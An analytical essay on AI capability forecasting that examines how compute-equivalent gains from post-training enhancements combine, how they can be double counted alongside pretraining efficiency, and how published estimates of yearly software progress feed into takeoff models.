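The figure of 1,200,000 can't be right. The plain PaLM models span a 67-fold range of compute. With a gain of 1,200,000, a plain model would need about 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM to match even the smallest Minerva. The estimate therefore extends the fitted line more than four orders of magnitude beyond data that cover less than two.

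The factor for voting is also inflated when scores without voting rise slowly with compute. If tenfold compute added only 4 points, an 11-point improvement from voting would count as a factor of 10^(11/4), or about 560. Nothing about voting suggests a factor that large, and in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated voting's gain without Minerva's fine-tuning at between 1.4 and 2 on five tests of mathematics, common sense and science.

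The lower bound of 67 is safer, but it doesn't show whether the gains stack, because it is the same with and without voting. Someone would have to train a larger plain model to find out whether voting adds any compute-equivalent gain.

GSM8K is more informative because Minerva's scores there stay close to PaLM's. Voting alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.7 and fine-tuning alone gave 5, so the combined gain would be 8.5 if the two multiplied. The fitted combined gain is 6, which suggests some overlap. However, the 1.7 comes from different models, and rounding could account for much of the difference.

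The survey's other combined figures have similar problems. Its gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of 30 for fine-tuning on human demonstrations and 130 for reinforcement learning on top of it. The models compared differed in size by a factor of only about 130, so nobody had compared InstructGPT with a plain model 3,900 times larger. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combined gains fall well below the product of the individual gains, partly because multiplying them soon produces implausible totals.

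### SaferAI's forecast

In March 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to forecast the combined gain for SaferAI, which wanted to know how much more dangerous a leaked or openly released model might become over time. They represented overlap with an exponent that they called composability:

G(A and B) = (larger gain) × (smaller gain)^c

With c = 1 the gains multiply, and with c = 0 the smaller gain adds nothing to the larger. Two gains of 3 with c = 0.5 give a combined gain of 5.2.

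They first lowered each published gain to their guess for an "average task". WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can browse the web, had a gain of 20 on question answering. They judged that this mattered for about two-fifths of the relevant kinds of task, so they used 8. Retrieval from a database had a gain of 2 but seemed very similar to browsing, so they gave it an exponent of 0.2, which raised the total for tools only to 8 × 2^0.2, or 9. They gave Toolformer's gain of 7 an exponent of 0.3, which brought the total to 9 × 7^0.3, or 16.

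By late 2023 the total compute-equivalent gains were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for solution selection and 169 for fine-tuning data. The formula for combining them keeps the largest in full, raises the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on, then multiplies the results. This gives about 45,000, whereas simple multiplication would give about 860 million.

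SaferAI says repeatedly that the exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Its fitted trend is one order of magnitude a year with the constant at 0.6. The trend falls to 0.6 orders with a constant of 0.3 and rises to 1.6 with 0.8, so the range SaferAI considers defensible is 4 to 40 times a year.

The table behind the forecast is probably missing an entry, because the total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique listed as adding nothing. Without the jump, the overall total would be about 19,000.

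Both totals look high compared with one of their own examples. They think no set of enhancements could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and that this limits GPT-2's possible gain on that skill to less than 10,000. The limit applies to one old model and one skill, but it shows why the combined gain from many enhancements should eventually stop growing.

SaferAI found one direct test of multiplication, on the HotpotQA questions. Compared with plain GPT-3.5, the ReAct scaffold added 9 points, the tree-search scaffold LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 4, 400 and 1,850, while multiplying the two separate gains gives 1,600. The scaffolds seem to combine slightly better than multiplication implies, but the difference is only one point, 49 against an expected 48. The result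 surprised SaferAI, which had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant and says it may have misread the published results.

### Enhancements that interfere

A fuller test runs every combination of the enhancements. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold parts: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning, and reflection (a prompt for the model to evaluate its own work after each step).

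On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with tools alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs. With all five parts it scored 0.177. On GSM8K, the model solved 22% of problems with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five parts. So a pair of enhancements can be worth less than the better one alone, and an exponent between 0 and 1 cannot represent this.

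Liu stresses that in every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the full scaffold. This is partly a selection effect, because the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat any other single score by luck. For example, tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run, well above their ten-run average.

The interaction also changed with the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 7 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Both figures come from single runs on 100 questions, and over ten runs the smaller model's drop was only 4 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested scored almost the same. The scaffolds allowed at most four steps of 256 tokens each, so larger models with higher limits might behave differently.

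Liu found that a formula that adds up the effects of the five parts predicts scores better than one that also includes interactions between them. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying gains, so this result seems to support multiplication, with some gains below 1. The support is weak because scores averaged 0.20 with tools and 0.04 without, and any formula that includes tools will capture most of that difference. Thirty-two scores are also too few to estimate ten pairwise interactions well.

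Reinforcement learning also provides evidence that gains overlap. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent training runs on the same base model largely improved on the same problems. In its additional checks, some problems improved more than others in a pattern common to all the runs, and this pattern explained 45% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 87% for another. No one stacked these runs on each other, but if two training methods mostly fix the same problems, a developer who uses both should expect much less than the product of their gains.

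### Better base models

Pretraining efficiency and an enhancement combine in the same way as two enhancements. If better pretraining is worth a factor p, and the enhancement is worth g on the improved base model, the total is p × g. Using a value of g measured on an older or smaller model can give the wrong total. In the earlier example, the calculator is worth 5 and the pretraining improvement is worth 3. If the calculator is worth only 2 on the new base model, the total is 6, not 15. If its gain instead rises to 7 because the new model is better at recognising when to use it, the total is 21.

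The gain from a post-training enhancement can grow or shrink as the underlying model improves. Davidson and colleagues note that worked examples in the prompt did little for the smallest versions of GPT-3, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. SaferAI, by contrast, mentions a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 gets less value from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped better-pretrained models more, which is a positive interaction. Fine-tuning on correct moves without lines of reasoning raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt at every scale, but its effect on the share solved at least once in 16 attempts shrank for larger models.

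Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why reinforcement learning might need a good base model. Reinforcement learning rewards successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. According to the article, the gain from reasoning training rather likely grows with scale, but no study has measured how that gain changes with compute. It is hard to measure because the training matters most for its effect on unfamiliar tasks, which have no agreed test, and because many earlier choices of data and training also affect the result.

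### What the pretraining experiments found

The best measurements of stacking come from pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models on web text and removed one modern component at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components were worth less than a factor of 2:

- A newer activation function (SwiGLU) was worth 1.17.
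- A newer way of encoding word order was worth 1.44.
- Moving the normalisation step to an earlier point in each layer was worth 1.87.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

They also built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once. The four individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. Across all the changes from the older LSTM network to the modern Transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

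The measured figures come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training curves, arguably a fairer comparison with the single-component tests, give 2.7 for the Retro comparison and 5.9 for the LSTM one, both still below the products.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that multiplying individual gains overstates the total. That is right for gains measured by *removing* parts, but most published gains for post-training enhancements come from *adding* a technique to a simpler system, and there the error can go the other way. Consider two techniques that are each worth 3 when added to a plain model:

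| Relationship | Gain of both together | Product of gains when added to the plain model | Product of gains when removed from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 5 | 9 | 2.8 |
| No interaction | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| They help each other | 15 | 9 | 25 |

In the first row, removing either technique reduces the gain from 5 to 3, a factor of 1.67, and 1.67² is 2.8, less than the full gain of 5. Overlap makes each part look unimportant when removed, because the other part still provides much of the same gain. A product that is too high after removals, as in these experiments, means that at least some of the parts depend on each other, since overlap alone can't produce it. This fits the explanation given by Gundlach and colleagues, who compare removing one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the original Model T.

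These results show that interactions among even a few small, well-understood changes can alter the total gain by a factor of two or three, but they are not evidence that post-training enhancements overlap.

#### Gains that grow with compute

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its scaling slope is steeper. When Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, the loss above its floor fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. The Retro Transformer's slope was −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the changes since 2017 act more like a constant factor.

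Their projected gain over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute divides as follows:

3,360 ≈ 352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The factor of 352 comes from switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer, and the factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes matter more at large scale, and together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 doesn't depend on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues had already reduced it to allow for the interactions they measured.

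The total is very sensitive to the measured slopes and has changed between versions of the paper. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930. The share that depends on scale has stayed near 90%, but it may be too low because the calculation assumes that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, provide a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute.

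When a gain changes with scale, the estimated rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but the same series has a constant twofold gain over ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who multiplies a pretraining gain by a post-training gain therefore needs both to be measured at the same level of compute and against matching baselines.

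None of these experiments measured post-training. Gundlach and colleagues place reasoning, reinforcement learning and scaffolds outside their study, so the 88% says nothing about how much of the gain from enhancements depends on scale. (Whether scale dependence would limit an AI takeoff is a separate question.)

### The same gain counted twice

Even if gains multiply perfectly, a forecaster can count the same improvement under two headings, which is easy to do with distillation. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Microsoft fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about a tenth of the training compute, so they record a post-training gain of about 10.

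Another researcher might estimate pretraining progress from a list of released models, with their dates, scores and total training compute. On that list, Orca matches ChatGPT with a tenth of the compute, which looks like a tenfold improvement in training efficiency. Multiplying this figure by the tenfold post-training gain gives 100, which counts the same tenfold improvement twice.

Both entries also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, as is usual with distillation. GPT-4 took about 240 times as much compute to train as Orca. Leaving this out treats GPT-4 as if it took no compute to train, but counting all of it toward Orca would be unfair, since OpenAI built GPT-4 for other purposes and many students can learn from one teacher.

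Synthetic data, which AI models write for use in training, makes it even harder to separate post-training gains from pretraining efficiency. Suppose a developer gives a model reasoning training and has it write millions of worked solutions, which then go into the pretraining data for the next base model. That base model will reach a given score with less compute, so pretraining appears to have become more efficient. If a forecaster then multiplies this efficiency gain by the gain from reasoning training on the *old* base model, they count part of the benefit of reasoning training twice.

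Double counting could affect a large share of measured progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that better data, including synthetic data and distillation, explains much of the apparent improvement in pretraining. Some studies still find very fast progress after attempts to exclude distilled models, so double counting is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress.

The remedy is to measure the two gains in sequence:

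total gain = (new base model over old base model) × (enhanced new model over new base model)

When a skill moves into pretraining, it raises the pretraining efficiency factor and lowers the post-training factor. The new base model's compute total should include the compute used to generate its synthetic training data and some of the compute used to train the teacher model.

### A factorial experiment

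Researchers would need a factorial experiment to measure stacking directly, testing every combination of enhancements on several base models. SaferAI describes the basic version as a loop over benchmarks and combinations, though it expects practical difficulties. Liu's study and *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) both have this form. The Lean study switches three kinds of tool on and off for an agent that translates mathematics into the proof language Lean, and it treats the agent with no tools as a plain model answering in one attempt. Expressing a gain as compute requires that kind of baseline, plus a curve showing how scores without enhancements rise with training compute.

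A modest version of the experiment might test reasoning training, a set of tools and majority voting, each on or off, which makes eight combinations. The base models should span four levels of compute, with an old and a new pretraining recipe at each level. A model with better data may already have a skill that a model with more compute lacks, so varying compute alone would miss some of the overlap between pretraining and post-training gains. This makes 64 cells, but only reasoning training changes the weights, so the whole design needs eight pretraining runs and eight reasoning-training runs, plus testing.

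The researchers would convert each score into compute with the curve for the plain models on the old recipe. For tools and voting, the interaction is then

I = log G(both) − log G(tools) − log G(voting)

Analysts should compute an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain separately for each base model. Comparing the gain on models trained with the old and new pretraining recipes, at the same compute, shows whether it multiplies with pretraining efficiency. Analysts should also report each enhancement's gain measured both by adding it to the plain model and by removing it from the full system, since the two results can differ a lot.

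Precision is a serious problem because the interaction depends on four scores. If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the interaction has an error of 4. In the example of the calculator and the Python interpreter, the overlap lowered the score by only 3.6 points, so such an experiment could easily miss it. Reducing the interaction's error to 1 point would take roughly 10,000 independent questions for each score. Giving every system the same questions would help, because a hard set then lowers all the scores together.

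Equal inference budgets matter more for combinations than for single enhancements. If reasoning makes answers 20 times as long and voting uses 64 answers per question, the combination takes 1,280 times as much compute to run. The largest plain model must also outscore the best combination. Otherwise, the researchers have only a lower bound on the combination's gain and can't calculate the interaction.

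## Turning one-off gains into an annual rate

A compute-equivalent gain is a one-time change in the level of efficiency, but a takeoff model requires the factor by which software improves each year. A technique worth 10× makes every later AI model ten times as efficient as it would have been, but it doesn't add to growth in later years, which has to come from new techniques.

To turn a gain into an annual rate, we have to specify how long it took. Suppose reasoning training is worth about 10× and developers took three years to get the full benefit. The gain then contributed a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, a year. If better pretraining methods contributed 3× a year and the two gains multiply, software improved by 3 × 2.15, or about 6.5× a year, and its doubling time fell from 7.6 months to 4.5. In the fourth year, the rate of improvement returns to 3× a year.

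| Year | Growth in that year | Total efficiency | Total without the 10× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5× | 6.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.5× | 42 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.5× | 270 | 27 |
| 4 | 3× | 810 | 81 |
| 5 | 3× | 2,430 | 243 |
| 6 | 3× | 7,290 | 729 |

A forecaster who measured the first three years and projected growth of 6.5× a year from there would expect a total of about 73,000 by year six, which is ten times too high. A forecaster who averaged all six years would get 4.4× a year, which doesn't match the rate for any year in the table.

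The three-year period is a judgement. If the whole gain had arrived in one year, that year's growth would have been 30×, and if it had taken five years, the combined rate would have been about 4.8× a year. Keeping the rate at 6.5× a year indefinitely would require another 10× gain every three years, on top of the enhancements already in use.

### What the published rates include

Most estimates of the yearly rate are based on the training compute, release date and measured capability of existing models. Researchers may pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen, or fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date.

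The best-known figure is about 3× a year, from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers only pretraining. Later estimates, which mostly use benchmark scores, include Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Whitfill and colleagues' work on time horizons, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Epoch AI's 2026 overview of these estimates, Anson Ho adds his own best guess and an informal figure from Anthropic's safety policy.

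| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures | Is post-training inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.23× at 10²³ FLOP | Small pretraining experiments, projected to larger scale | No |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on method | Compute needed for an equal score on Epoch AI's combined index | Partly |
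| Informal regressions on the same index | 8× to 30×, depending on which models count | The same | Partly |
| Scher (2025) | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | Least compute needed to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | Yes, in the scores |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× (2× to 40×) | Compute needed for equal capability, from a statistical model | Partly |
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3× | An informal estimate, published without reasoning | It covers nothing else |
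| Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) | 10× (4× to 40×) | Guesses about how enhancements combine on an average task | It covers nothing else |
| Ho (2026) | 10× (2× to 50×) | A best guess that counts all training compute | Yes |

The overview also lists Davidson and colleagues' estimates of 5× to 30× for single enhancements, and roughly 10× for early reasoning models. Both figures are one-off gains, so neither can be compared with the yearly factors.

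The models in these datasets have been through post-training, so their scores reflect it, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining because developers publish little about the rest. Epoch AI's overview therefore labels Scher's estimate "mostly pre-training", which is right about the compute figures. MIRI describes the same estimate as including post-training, which is right about the scores.

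The central estimates differ by a factor of nearly thirty, and much of the spread comes from the choice of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies a 5¹²-fold gain per year, or more than 200 million times. Ho rejects this as an outlier, but a milder form of the same problem occurs whenever a few models determine the slope, because a model that used its compute inefficiently exaggerates the progress made by the next one.

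The estimate from the informal regressions depends heavily on which models are included. It is about 20× a year on the whole dataset and about the same without distilled models. Restricting the data to models that set a new record for compute efficiency raises it to about 30×, but also excluding distilled models lowers it to about 8×.

Scher's figure is also narrower than the term "software progress" suggests. It measures catch-up, meaning how quickly *someone* reaches an existing level of capability with less compute, which is where distillation helps most. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

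Ho's 2024 paper used a statistical model that assumed every developer had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

Even so, Ho thinks that "several times a year" is a fair reading of the evidence. He cites, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. That works out at 2× to 5× a year. His guess of 10× is higher because it includes post-training, but he is uneasy about what it implies. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

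### Counting post-training twice

Multiplying one of the benchmark-based rates by a further factor for post-training counts post-training gains twice. Suppose pretraining methods improve by 3× a year and post-training by 2.15×, as in the example above. A researcher who compares the benchmark scores of released models will find 6.5× a year, since those scores already reflect reasoning training. Multiplying by Anthropic's informal 3× estimate then gives 19× a year. After three years, the forecast is 7,290× instead of 270×, too high by a factor of 27.

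The multiplication is valid for the 2024 estimate of 3×, because how well a base model predicts text does not depend on any later training. The two factors still have to cover the same years. A forecaster can also add an enhancement that the models lacked when they were tested, such as a specialised scaffold, but can count only the part of its gain that those models did not already have.

Benchmark-based rates can also be too high before anyone adds a factor for post-training enhancements. Suppose two models, released a year apart, each used 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, but the older one had almost no reinforcement learning and the newer one used another 10²⁵ FLOP for it. If the dataset records only pretraining compute, it omits half of the newer model's compute, and the measured efficiency gain for that year is twice what it should be. The error grows with reinforcement learning's share of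 total compute.

#### The missing compute figures

The obvious solution is to estimate the post-training rate separately, with the same three kinds of data. Scores and release dates are available, but post-training compute is public for only a few models, and the figures for some of those are inconsistent.

Without knowing how much reinforcement learning each model had, the calculation cannot separate better methods from more compute. Suppose two models have the same pretraining, and the newer one scores 10 points higher. If both had the same amount of reinforcement learning, the whole gain came from better methods or data. If the newer model had ten times as much, and the old method would also have gained 10 points from that increase, the methods did not improve. The public information is consistent with both cases.

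More scores wouldn't help. Release dates are a poor substitute for compute because the two rise together, so a regression can't separate their effects on the score. Ho concludes that there is too little public data to work out a trend, which leaves Anthropic's unexplained 3× as the main published estimate.

### Byrnes's criticism

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that three estimates of the rate of progress agree only by coincidence. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance was halving about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues found about 3× a year. Byrnes thinks these figures measure three different things and that the first two are misleading.

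He objects that the 2024 figure counts the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as new progress. If that advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, developers who switched to the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards would still show a further tenfold improvement in software by 2025, or about 39% a year.

Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of 4× a year more puzzling. Over seven years, that rate compounds to a factor of about 16,000. Apart from the Transformer itself and a well-tuned way of training it, Byrnes can find less than a factor of 10 from better learning algorithms since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He suspects that some of Amodei's improvements also appear in estimates of compute growth. For example, a company that buys more chips might go from using 60% of its chips' capacity to using 40%, then work hard to get back to 60%. An estimate that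 counts the recovery as a 1.5× software gain, and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, counts the recovery twice.

The remaining 3× concerns the cost of running a model at a fixed quality. Byrnes accepts this figure and thinks it mostly reflects distilling ever-better large models into small ones.

As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He roughly divides this reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning to particular hardware and 8× from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. Learning algorithms alone account for about 1.3× a year.

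Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, asked for corrections. Several commenters thought his factor for learning algorithms was too small. One listed over a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about 2× by itself. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that the paper covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023, the same period as Epoch AI's study, so Muon and reinforcement learning were outside its scope. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei's 4× figure was for the current annual rate, not for every year since 2018. Byrnes doubts that progress is much faster now than in 2020, when more easy improvements were left to find.

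One commenter defended Epoch AI's method because its data include many models trained at different dates and scales, which should in principle separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. The commenter conceded that the two are so strongly correlated in practice that the results are very noisy. Ho, the study's lead author, largely accepts the point about scale but notes that the supporting experiments extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

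Byrnes puts reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning in a category of changes that are important but not really measurable as efficiency. In the reply most relevant to post-training, a commenter objected that they are measurable, because a small model with them can match a much larger base model without them. The compute-equivalent gain rests on the same reasoning, which seems right wherever the larger base model can do the task at all. Byrnes answered that he was asking whether these techniques could explain the two rates he was criticising, not playing them down. He thinks they can't explain those rates, since the 2024 study measured text prediction and Amodei discusses reasoning training separately.

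The criticism is strong against using the 3× pretraining rate to measure how fast people invent better algorithms. It is much weaker against Ho's 10×, which includes better data and post-training by design, but that estimate rests on a judgement about data that nobody has.

### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's 2026 work gives the best evidence on whether reasoning models caused a one-time jump in capabilities, faster annual progress, or both. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

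In mid-September 2024, the fitted reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the older trend line, a jump worth roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older trend, if extended, would have been near 144. The initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of that 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. If reasoning had been a one-off gain, the gap would have stayed at 4.7 points.

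The steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that *software* progress sped up, because the index also rises when developers use more compute. Reinforcement-learning compute grew extremely fast over part of this period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of tasks that AI can complete, includes a scenario in which time horizons continue to double every 3.5 months for now, then return to the earlier doubling time of 7 months by the end of 2026. This slowdown would make sense if much of the faster trend came from growth in reinforcement learning that developers cannot sustain.

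There was little sign of it by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 that month, almost exactly on the 14-point line.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, though the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

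### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 a further acceleration appeared in data from Anthropic. After eleven weeks examining the company's internal benchmark results, training data and staff interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

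The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) puts progress at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

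The estimate also depends on what METR compares Anthropic with. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, so a return to the industry's pace would look like an acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a version of this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice. GPT-6 Astra falls on the old line, which fits this reading. But METR also had data on unreleased models, which the public index cannot reflect, and it judged that causes other than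 AI mattered mainly in late 2025.

Part of the change could be another one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The remaining points fit a sudden improvement with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A jump alone does not fit the data, so some of the acceleration is probably a faster growth rate, but projecting the full factor of two would treat the jump as if it recurred every year.

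#### What this does to an older rate

If an index like AECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the index's pace means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute, not doubling it. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the increase must come from better software. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software would then have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

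For example, if training compute grows 4× a year and software 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year. At twice that pace, effective compute grows 144× (12²) a year, so software has to grow 36× if training compute still grows 4×. The table repeats this calculation for a starting rate of 10× and for smaller accelerations.

| Pace compared with before | Software rate if it was 3× | Software rate if it was 10× |
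|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5× | 21× |
| 1.4 times | 8× | 44× |
| 2 times | 36× | 400× |

I would not put the bottom row into a forecast, since a small error in the measured pace changes it enormously, and AECI may not rise linearly with effective compute. METR warns that benchmark overfitting could have raised its estimate and that the result may not apply to less well-defined work. But the table shows that a rate fitted to earlier years could be far too low for Anthropic today, even if the true acceleration is only 1.4.

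The starting rate also has to come from the right period. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, whereas the well-known 3× rate describes pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Doubling the older rate would leave out whatever changed in between, including the arrival of reasoning models.

A takeoff model usually calculates AI's contribution to research separately, so its starting rate should exclude that contribution. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, everything else raised the pace by a factor of only 1.2 (the top row of the table). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier without any increase in research effort. The starting rate should include that part of the speed-up for as long as it lasts.

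## How takeoff models enter post-training gains

Every takeoff model needs a figure for how fast software improves, and whoever builds the model has to decide what that figure covers. In the earlier example, pretraining methods improve by 3× a year, and post-training enhancements add 2.15× a year for as long as the gain from reasoning lasts. A modeller can do four things with the 2.15:

- Leave it out. Software improves 3× a year, and the forecast is about base models.
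- Fold it into one efficiency rate. The modeller measures released models, finds 6.5× a year and doesn't separate the two sources.
- Add it as a separate factor. The total is still 6.5×, but the modeller can lower the 2.15 later if new enhancements stop coming.
- Count it as capability outside effective compute. Software improves 3× a year, and the modeller adds, without a number, that chatbots are also turning into agents.

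The figure matters for both the initial speed of software progress and the returns to software R&D, *r*, which determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Modellers often treat post-training differently in the two cases. The table compares Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023); the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; Eth and Davidson's paper on software intelligence explosions; Davidson and Houlden's sequel to that paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025); and the AI Futures Model.

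| Model | Post-training in the speed of software progress | Post-training in the condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | No separate term; depends on the rate the user enters | The same |
| Aschenbrenner | Outside effective compute, as "unhobbling" | No formal condition |
| Eth and Davidson | Partly folded in | Separate factor of up to 2, shared with faster thinking |
| Davidson and Houlden | Folded in | Separate factor of 1.45 |
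| AI Futures Model | Folded in through capability scores | Folded in |

Davidson's framework represents software with a single quantity. Its growth rate excludes post-training gains if the user estimates it from base models, and includes them if the user estimates it from the benchmark scores of released models. A reader can't tell from the output whether those gains were included.

The framework's distance, a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, has to cover the same kinds of progress as its speed. If a modeller estimates such a distance by assuming systems already have excellent tools and scaffolds, and then includes new tools and scaffolds in the speed, the modeller counts them twice.

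Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. He puts training from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, tools and scaffolds in a third category, "unhobbling", because they release abilities that a model already has. He cites the compute-equivalent gains in the 2023 survey but doesn't add them to his yearly total. When he argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, he counts the decade as five orders of magnitude, which is ten years of growth in algorithmic efficiency without unhobbling.

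### From eight months to six

Eth and Davidson begin with Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. They consider this too slow because it covers only base models. They also use an informal estimate of running costs, in which the number of tokens a dollar buys at a fixed level of performance has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. They round this to 4 months but consider it too fast because part of the saving came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on 6 months, midway between the two.

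Doubling times of 8, 6 and 4 months correspond to yearly factors of 2.8×, 4× and 8×. The 6-month figure averages the 8-month training figure with the 4-month running-cost figure, so the step from 8 to 6 doesn't measure post-training gains. Eth and Davidson say that even the running-cost figure misses some enhancements. If the whole step were due to post-training, enhancements would be worth 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4× a year. At that pace, a tenfold gain like the one Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models would take more than six years.

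The growth estimate also depends on the averaging method. The two estimates are 1.5 and 3 doublings a year, which average 2.25. That gives a doubling time of 5.3 months and growth of 4.8× a year. Averaging the doubling times instead gives growth of 4× a year.

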